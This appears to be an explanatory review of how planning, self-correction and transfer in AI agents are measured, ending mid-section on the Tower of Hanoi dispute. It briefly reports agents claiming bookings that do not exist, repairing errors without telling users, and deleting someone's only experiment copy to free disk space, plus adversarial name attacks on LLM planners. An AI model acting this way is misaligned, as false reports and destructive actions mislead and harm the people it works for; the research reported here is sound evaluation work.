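# Long-horizon planning, self-correction and cross-domain transfer in current AI systems: the evidence and how it is measured

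## What do planning, self-correction and transfer mean for an AI system?

For an AI system, planning means deciding which steps to take towards a goal and in what order. Planning is long-horizon when the goal is many steps away. Self-correction means finding and fixing one's own mistakes. Transfer means doing better at one kind of task because of learning on another. A system left to work alone for hours needs all three, because a long job has many steps, some of them go wrong, and the job rarely matches anything the system was trained on.

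### The systems under test

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that predicts text. Developers feed it an enormous quantity of writing and adjust the values until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts its values to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, after several of the best-known negative findings about planning and self-correction had been published.

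A model's context is the text it can see at a given moment, including the user's request, any documents or web pages it has opened, and its own earlier output. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as a search or a click, sees the result, and chooses the next action. The harness is the software that runs this loop and supplies the model's tools and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, supports this approach. It reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

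Chen and colleagues also object to the habit of using "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" interchangeably. "Long-horizon" describes a task that requires many steps, "long-context" describes a model that can take in a lot of text at once, and "long-term memory" describes a whole system's ability to keep information from one session to the next. A harness can help a short-context model complete a long task by summarising earlier steps, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later. A model with a very long context may still start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

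### Planning and execution

Execution means carrying out steps that have already been decided on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning from execution using the example of an agent that books flights. Its plan might be to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of every flight, apply any discounts, then choose based on cost and travel time. Execution is working through those steps without dropping a flight or misreading a price. They also treat knowledge of how to do each kind of step as a separate ingredient.

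Separating planning from execution makes both abilities testable. To measure execution alone, a researcher gives the model a correct plan and all the knowledge it needs, then counts how many steps it completes before its first mistake. To measure planning alone, the researcher grades the plan before anyone acts on it, looking for a misread goal, a missing prerequisite or a tool that does not do what the plan assumes. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses this second method, so good plans with poor results point to a fault in execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that do badly because they stray from a good plan and agents that do badly because they faithfully follow a plan poorly suited to the task.

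Some researchers want a stricter definition of planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes step-by-step reasoning as "greedy", meaning that the agent picks the action that looks best at the time without working out where it leads. For example, a greedy agent might buy the cheapest flight without checking whether it lands after the last train into town. The distinction is useful, but it concerns how a system makes its choices, and most tests record only the choices. A test can still check whether a plan, if carried out correctly, would reach the goal within the constraints, regardless of how the system produced it.

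Task length is commonly measured in actions or in human working time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts the smallest number of effective actions that would complete the task, so an easy task doesn't count as long just because an agent takes fifty actions on it. By this count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. Human working time is used to define an agent's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks on which researchers predict the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task in ten minutes.

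### Correction with and without outside help

Intrinsic self-correction is when a model revises its answer without any outside information about whether the answer was right, for example when it is simply asked to look over its work. The term comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A model that responds to a failed software test, a tool's error message or a person's complaint is correcting with external feedback. Only intrinsic self-correction shows that the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones unaided.

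Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide self-correction into a first answer, feedback on it, and a refined answer, and they set conditions for a fair test. The first answer has to be the model's best effort, because a careless first prompt leaves errors that the second can easily fix. The procedure also must not use the answer key. Some early experiments used it to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised a correct answer into a wrong one. This makes revision look much safer than it would be in use, where no answer key is available.

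An agent gets information from its surroundings after nearly every action, but that information often doesn't reveal its mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a success message, because the command did work. The paper also divides recovery into parts, since an agent can repair the damage without telling the user, or repair it and never finish the original job. Its test restores the exact situation just after an error, lets different agents continue from there, and scores each part separately.

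### Near and far transfer

To test for transfer, researchers train one copy of a model on task A, leave another copy without that training, and give both task B. If the trained copy does better on B, learning has transferred. The transfer is near when A and B are similar, as with two hotel-booking sites, and far when they are dissimilar, as with mathematics and travel booking, though there is no sharp line between the two. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that what a person learns in one situation carries over to another to the extent that the two have elements in common.

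It is hard to establish that a task is new to a language model, because the training data covers so much of what people have written that it may already include the test question or a close copy. This is called contamination, and it can make memory look like transfer. Testers can counter it with obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with random strings but keeps its structure. A person who solves a puzzle by its logic should still be able to solve it, though perhaps more slowly. If a model's score drops sharply, the model was probably relying on familiar wording, but the random strings may also be harder to work with.

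### Two meanings of "stable"

People who ask whether an AI system's abilities are stable may want to know whether it succeeds again when given the same task again. The usual measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test built around customer-service tasks, introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

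pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The tester then averages over tasks. Take an agent that succeeds in six attempts out of eight, and set k to 3. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight attempts, and 20 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 36%. Since only two attempts failed, any three must include a success, and pass@3 is 100%. Both figures describe the same eight attempts. The first matters to a customer who expects the right service every time, the second to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works.

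An average success rate hides this kind of instability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random. For example, an agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest averages 50%. Its pass^3 is also 50%, and its users can learn which tasks to give it. An agent with an even chance on every task has the same average, but its pass^3 is 12.5% and its users can't predict which tasks it will complete.

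"Stable" can also mean that the agent works as well late in a task as it did at the start. Success rates fall as tasks get longer even if the agent gets no worse. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes forty steps without error with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is therefore a better measure of stability. In this example it stays at 1% per step, so the agent is stable. If it were 1% for the first twenty steps and 3% for the last twenty, the chance of completing all forty without error would be about 44%, and the difference from 67% would be due to the agent getting worse.

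*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) combines the two meanings in a "reliability decay curve", which plots pass^k against task length. A flat curve is a good result under both meanings. A falling curve is ambiguous, because both a constant and a rising hazard rate would produce one. Distinguishing between them requires a record of where in each run the failure occurred.

### A trip in forty steps

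Suppose someone asks an agent to book a trip to a three-day conference in a small town, with a hotel within walking distance of the venue, for under €900 in total. The traveller needs a flight, a room and a regional train ticket, and even a perfect agent would need forty actions to book them. When the agent finishes, a program checks the reservation systems and marks the run as failed. It ignores the agent's closing message because, as Anthropic notes, an agent can claim to have made a booking that does not exist.

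Perhaps the plan was bad. The agent carried out each step as it intended but in the wrong order, buying a non-refundable flight at step 12 before looking for a room. The conference had filled the town, and the cheapest room within walking distance took the total past €900.

Or the plan was sound, but the agent made a mistake in carrying it out. At step 36, while booking a rail ticket that could not be changed or refunded, it entered the 14th instead of the 15th, the date in its notes. The mistake only became noticeable after the agent had paid.

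Suppose the same slip happens on the hotel form at step 22, and the booking can be cancelled for free. The agent opens the confirmation page, which shows the wrong date, but carries on without fixing the booking, even though it has eighteen steps left. The run fails because the agent doesn't notice a minor slip. Wang and colleagues describe a similar lapse, in which an agent kept acting as though it had reached one person's profile page while the browser still showed another's.

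Alternatively, the agent may plan well, type carefully and check its work on the large travel sites but fail on the regional railway's website. The calendar there clears the return date whenever the outward date changes, which none of the familiar sites do. This would be a failure of transfer, because the agent would have bought the same ticket without trouble on a site it knew.

The checking program returns "fail" in every case. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) call such a result "a single bit" in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. It doesn't show which ability was missing, so a tester has to change one thing and run the task again to find out.

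| Change to the test | What success would then suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Give the agent a sound plan | The original plan was at fault |
| Have dependable software carry out the agent's own plan | The plan was good and execution was at fault |
| Resume just after the slip and tell the agent that it made a mistake | The agent could repair the error but had not noticed it |
| Move the same booking to a familiar website | The agent's skill did not transfer to the unfamiliar site |

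A single rerun is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds half the time may pass the second time by luck. The causes of failure also overlap, as when the odd calendar leads the agent to the wrong date and the agent then doesn't notice the error. To separate them, Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each run, then sorted the mistakes into original faults and knock-on effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* likewise recommends reading the full records of runs, because average pass rates hide these differences.

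A pass can also mislead. If the agent had booked the hotel twice and cancelled neither booking, a program that checked only for a valid itinerary would still have passed the run. In tests by Dokme and colleagues, some runs passed even though a duplicate payment remained. One agent studied by Rahman and colleagues passed after deleting the only copy of someone's experiment to free disk space.

### Why researchers disagree

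Influential studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models could not dependably produce valid plans and tended to make their answers worse when revising them without outside help. Those studies mostly tested models that came before reasoning models, and later work has overturned some of their findings. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that critics had mistaken slips in execution for an inability to reason or plan. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues found that newer models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do improve their own answers on certain tasks, most clearly where an answer is easy to check. Other doubts remain. In November 2026, Dokme and colleagues tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, and found that agents resuming a task just after an error still seldom recovered fully, even with guidance on how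 to repair it.

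## Can current models work out a plan for a new problem?

The early findings that models could not plan came mainly from classical planning, a branch of AI research decades older than language models. Each problem lists every permitted action, so a program can check every step of a proposed plan. Models now do much better on these tests. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 360 new problems. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, solved 245, more than any of the three specialist planning programs they ran for comparison.

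### A problem that a program can check

A formal planning problem consists of a domain, a starting state and a goal. The domain lists the permitted actions, the facts that must hold before each action (its preconditions), and the facts that each action makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

In symbols, a state s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action a is allowed in s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that all its preconditions are among those facts. Carrying it out produces the new state

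s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is allowed when its turn comes and the final state contains the whole goal. A program called a validator applies this rule one action at a time, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which became a standard set of planning tests, gives an example with four coloured blocks. A red block sits on a blue one, and a yellow block sits on an orange one. A hand can hold one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is to get the orange block onto the red one, which can be done in four steps.

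| Step | What must be true first | The same step in disguise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty | Feast d from c |
| Put down yellow | The hand is holding yellow | Succumb d |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty | Attack c |
| Stack orange on red | The hand is holding orange, and nothing is on red | Overcome c from a |

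If a model left out the second step, the validator would reject the plan at the third step, because the hand would still be holding the yellow block. GPT-4 solved this problem in six steps. It also unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table. PlanBench counted the plan as a success because its main test requires only a valid plan, not the shortest one.

The right-hand column comes from Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version of the same problem. An empty hand becomes "harmony", and "is on" becomes "craves", so the goal is for object c to crave object a. The prompt still states every rule. To attack an object, for example, harmony must hold and the object must have the properties "province" and "planet", which stand for having nothing on top and being on the table. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Neither version affects a classical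 planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Drew McDermott, who disguised problems in the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs would work in any domain.

### The argument that models cannot plan

In that 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks each. It solved 210 when the problems used ordinary names, one when the names were misleading and none when they were random. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each, with ordinary names, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. They concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching familiar patterns, because changing the names should not affect reasoning. Further evidence for this is that GPT-4 did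 not reliably do better on problems with short solutions, whereas a system that worked through the steps would.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued from such results that language models in general cannot plan, or check plans, by themselves. They described what models do as "approximate retrieval", meaning that models produce something close to plans from their training data. One of their reasons was that a model takes a constant time to produce each piece of text, however hard the question. They argued that no such system could be reasoning properly on its own.

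They also thought that people who reported successful planning had confused knowing what goes into a plan with fitting the steps together so that none interferes with another. A model can list what a wedding needs, and the list looks like a plan because nobody tries to carry it out exactly as written. They proposed letting the model suggest plans and having outside software check them. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 repaired 41 of 50 failed blocks problems within 15 rounds of feedback from a validator, but only 5 of 50 when the names were misleading.

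The name test was strong evidence about GPT-4. The argument from computation was weaker, because a model can spend more time on a hard problem by writing more before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview did this. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* and regarded it as a new kind of system. It solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. None of the earlier models they compared had reached 5% with misleading names.

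o1-preview still had obvious limits. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, even with ordinary names. Long plans leave more room for slips in execution as well as for bad planning, a confusion that also ran through the 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Impossible problems exposed a different weakness. The researchers altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal, and o1-preview produced a full plan anyway for 54 of them. It correctly called 27 impossible.

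### A harder test and newer models

PlanBench's blocks problems involve at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on larger problems, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Every model received the rules, the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A validator checked the answers.

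The language models were compared with strong planners. LAMA, a common research baseline, solved 204 of the 360 problems. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had won two tracks of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The table compares the best of these planners with two of the language models, both on problems with ordinary names and on problems where random strings replace the names.

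| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
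| Rovers (planetary vehicles collecting data) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to marked squares) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is too small to show which system is better. Each model attempted each problem only once, and some scores changed in unexpected ways. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, presumably by luck. The result does show that language models can solve some such problems. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729.

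The total also combines very different results across domains. Gemini solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where much the same sequence of actions recurs many times, but 22 fewer in Rovers and Sokoban. In Rovers, several vehicles must divide up the work of sampling, photographing and transmitting. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the goal unreachable.

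A study of smaller models may explain this unevenness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to 11 open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They looked for the fewest underlying abilities that would account for the pattern of right and wrong answers, and settled on two. The first is judging whether an action is currently allowed and what it would change. The second is judging what can be reached from a given state and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. In the blocks example, for instance, the orange block must be in the hand at some point.

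Their best-fitting formula for the chance of a right answer multiplies the two:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on each, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 30% chance on the second has a 27% chance overall, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability and hardly changed the second. Sokoban seems to depend heavily on the second, but the study did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, so applying its finding there is guesswork.

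Classical planners still need far less computing power than language models. They run on one processor core and, according to Corrêa and colleagues, typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the problems with ordinary names, needs more than 1,000 GiB of specialised memory to run. There is therefore little reason to give a language model a problem already written in PDDL. Language models are attractive because they can also take a problem in ordinary language, with details missing.

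For all 360 problems, any valid plan counted as correct. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every stack apart, laid all the blocks on the table and built the goal from there. This always works and needs very little search, but it can use many unnecessary moves. Finding a shortest plan is harder because the planner has to rule out every shorter one. Corrêa and colleagues did not test this, and they say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in finding shortest plans.

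Results on shortest plans come from easier problems and older models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) reported results on 40 small solvable tasks, of which GPT-4o solved 31 with its best prompt. Across the models in the study, 83% of successful plans were as short as possible. That is encouraging, but small tasks allow few wasted moves, and the figure excludes the tasks that models failed.

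### Old puzzles under new names

A freshly generated Sokoban problem is new, but models' training data probably includes many discussions of how to solve Sokoban. A model might recognise the puzzle from its structure even when every name is a random string. If so, a good score with random names would still depend partly on memory.

Corrêa and colleagues could examine this because Gemini models show their working. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Its score fell by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have collapsed only in the second group. The equal losses are good evidence against the simple version of the objection, though a model might use a resemblance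 that doesn't appear in its working.

Names still matter, and how much depends on the model. With random names, GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually replaced the names in 40 blocks problems given to an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. The model solved 67.5% of them with every name intact, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same throughout, so the names almost certainly caused the drop, though its size is uncertain with only 40 problems.

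In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) searched for names that would do as much damage as possible, instead of using random strings. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to invent names, rewarding it when another model's plan failed. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. In one easy task, an agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the adversarial names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 93%, 57% and 16%. When the models could see the result of each action before choosing the next, their success rates with the adversarial names rose to 53% for DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for o4-mini.

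Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the hostile names stood for. On another simple task, it recovered most of the meanings, and it usually planned successfully when they rewrote the problem using its translation. It could therefore interpret the rules and plan separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. GPT-4 had a deeper weakness, since it still solved only 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems when Valmeekam and colleagues supplied the translation in the prompt in 2024.

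These attacks measure the worst case, since the names were chosen because they cause failures. The study didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model least affected by random strings, so it is unknown whether it would also do well with names chosen this way. For DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, the results show that success with one set of substitute names doesn't guarantee success with another.

Meaningful names don't always help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a Python program that would solve any problem in a domain, then ran it. Some models did as well or better when arbitrary symbols replaced the names, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)". This counts against the theory that models plan only by recalling familiar wording. However, the task tests a different skill, because the model only has to find a general method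 and the program chooses the individual steps.

### Evidence from inside the models

A validator can show that a plan works, but not whether the model looked ahead or just chose whichever step looked best at the time. To find out, researchers have begun to examine the numbers a model computes internally while it writes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, partly to learn how it writes rhymes. In an example from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found candidate rhymes already active at the break between the lines, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then composed that line to end in "rabbit". The researchers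 had guessed that it wrote word by word with little forethought.

A rhyme word can be present inside a model without influencing what the model writes next. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests for this influence directly, on a wider range of models. The researchers altered a model's internal values at the end of the first line, a technique known as steering, and this changed both the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words leading up to it. The change in those earlier words is the stronger evidence of planning, because it means the model was fitting the middle of the line to an ending it had not yet written.

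This is planning on a very small scale. *What's the Plan?* notes that rhyming well enough takes only limited planning, and that fairly simple programs had managed it before. Neither study followed a model through anything like a 200-step delivery plan. A reasoning model may also do much of its planning in its written working, where it can try a step, find a problem and go back. Still, the rhyme results show that a system trained to predict the next word can prepare for a later one.

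Internal evidence can also show why a model fails. In their study of two planning abilities, Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time. In some cases, then, the model contained the information needed for the right judgement but did not use it. A test score cannot distinguish this failure from one in which the information is missing. However, part of the gap may come from the probe's training on labelled examples for exactly this task.

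### When information is missing or changes

In most of these tests the model knows every relevant fact at the start, and nothing changes unless it acts. Someone booking a conference trip has neither advantage, because rooms sell out and some prices appear only late in the process.

PlanBench includes a simple test of replanning. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another block. The model is told exactly what changed and has to plan again from there. GPT-4 solved 48.1% of these problems, compared with 34.3% when it planned from the beginning, perhaps because part of the work was sometimes already done. The test doesn't measure whether a model can discover the change for itself, as an agent at work would often have to.

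An agent that lacks information it needs has to explore. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent may have to search several places for the object it needs. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a success rate of 98.5% on 134 unfamiliar chores, with a limit of 50 steps each. But EvoPlan is a robot-planning system that combines a language model, here the open model Qwen3-32B, with formal planning methods. On blocks problems with misleading or random names, EvoPlan solved 74% and 78.7% respectively, while a language model planning directly solved none. EvoPlan's success with the chores therefore supports the kind of partnership that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't show how well the model would have explored alone.

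Kambhampati and colleagues had also warned against overinterpreting ALFWorld results, because agents there can often succeed without working out how one part of a task affects another. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard can try the next one, whereas an agent that buys a non-refundable flight to a town with no rooms left can't undo the purchase.

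## Why do models fail when an easy task gets longer?

Even a sound plan fails if the model slips while carrying it out, and small error rates compound, as in the earlier example of forty steps at 99% accuracy. In general, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently and without repairing mistakes, completes t steps without error with probability p^t. To find the length H that it completes with success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

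H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. Even a low error rate per step therefore makes a long task likely to fail. But an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, makes the task that the model has an even chance of completing ten times longer. When accuracy per step is close to 100%, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length.

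People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model writes text one piece at a time). Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that models can improve rapidly on long tasks even when their scores on short ones have almost stopped rising.

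*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long computer tasks into segments and reports that, on average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, 47% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs had no failure, compared with 16% of GLM-5.3-Flash's. These figures illustrate the formula but don't test it, because the paper uses a kind of average that gives roughly the overall result when multiplied across the segments, even if the success rate changes along the way. They therefore don't show whether real agents fail at a constant rate.

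### A task with the planning removed

To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words given in each turn serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the necessary facts. In one example, the first turn gives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The next turn gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), so the total becomes −39.

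The researchers measured accuracy in several ways. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if it started from a wrong total. Turn accuracy is the same measure for a whole turn, which may contain several steps. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. If a model answered 58 instead of 57 and then correctly updated that total to −38, its second turn would count as correct, but it would already have failed the task. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the model is getting worse at updating the total, whereas task accuracy would fall even if the model made mistakes at a constant rate.

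Researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn without letting them write out their working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones had the same plan and facts. When the researchers tested looking up a number and adding two numbers as separate tasks, the models did both almost perfectly over many turns. The models struggled to do the two together while keeping track of a total.

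Turn accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the models did not have the constant p that the formula assumes.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model might get worse because its context is growing or because the context contains its own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

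Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they too became less accurate as more errors were planted in it.

Reasoning before answering did remove the effect in Qwen3 models. In reasoning mode, they were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or they may approach each turn afresh because the working from earlier turns is removed from the history. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, though that test is less reliable because the researchers had to invent working to accompany the planted errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first but filled up its context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models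 sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. Without writing out their reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. The researchers then measured the most steps each leading 2025 model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table uses the p^t formula to convert each result into a constant error rate.

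| Model | Steps in one turn | Equivalent error rate per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The step counts are approximate, since each model attempted only 20 to 50 examples. All four models have since had successors.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that one part of an easy task can stay reliable as the task gets longer while another part gets worse. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write a running count, add two numbers, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats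 referred to codes from much further back.

Serval then added ten to the count at one point in the history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because every later update was correct and only the starting point was wrong. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

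One possible remedy is to remove the mistakes from the model's context. Sinha and colleagues found that showing only the most recent turns helped, but their task needs nothing from the past except the latest total. An agent's mistakes can also change the world outside its context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks in which an earlier agent had saved a wrong value. Altering the record to show that the agent had saved the right value reduced the share of the next few items that the models got right from 50% to 44%. The models got 66% right with a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51% with a note that contained no useful information.

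### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people read as evidence that reasoning models do not really reason. The paper tested models on puzzles that could be made gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

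The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped almost to zero on larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts and the nine-disk puzzle in practically none. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

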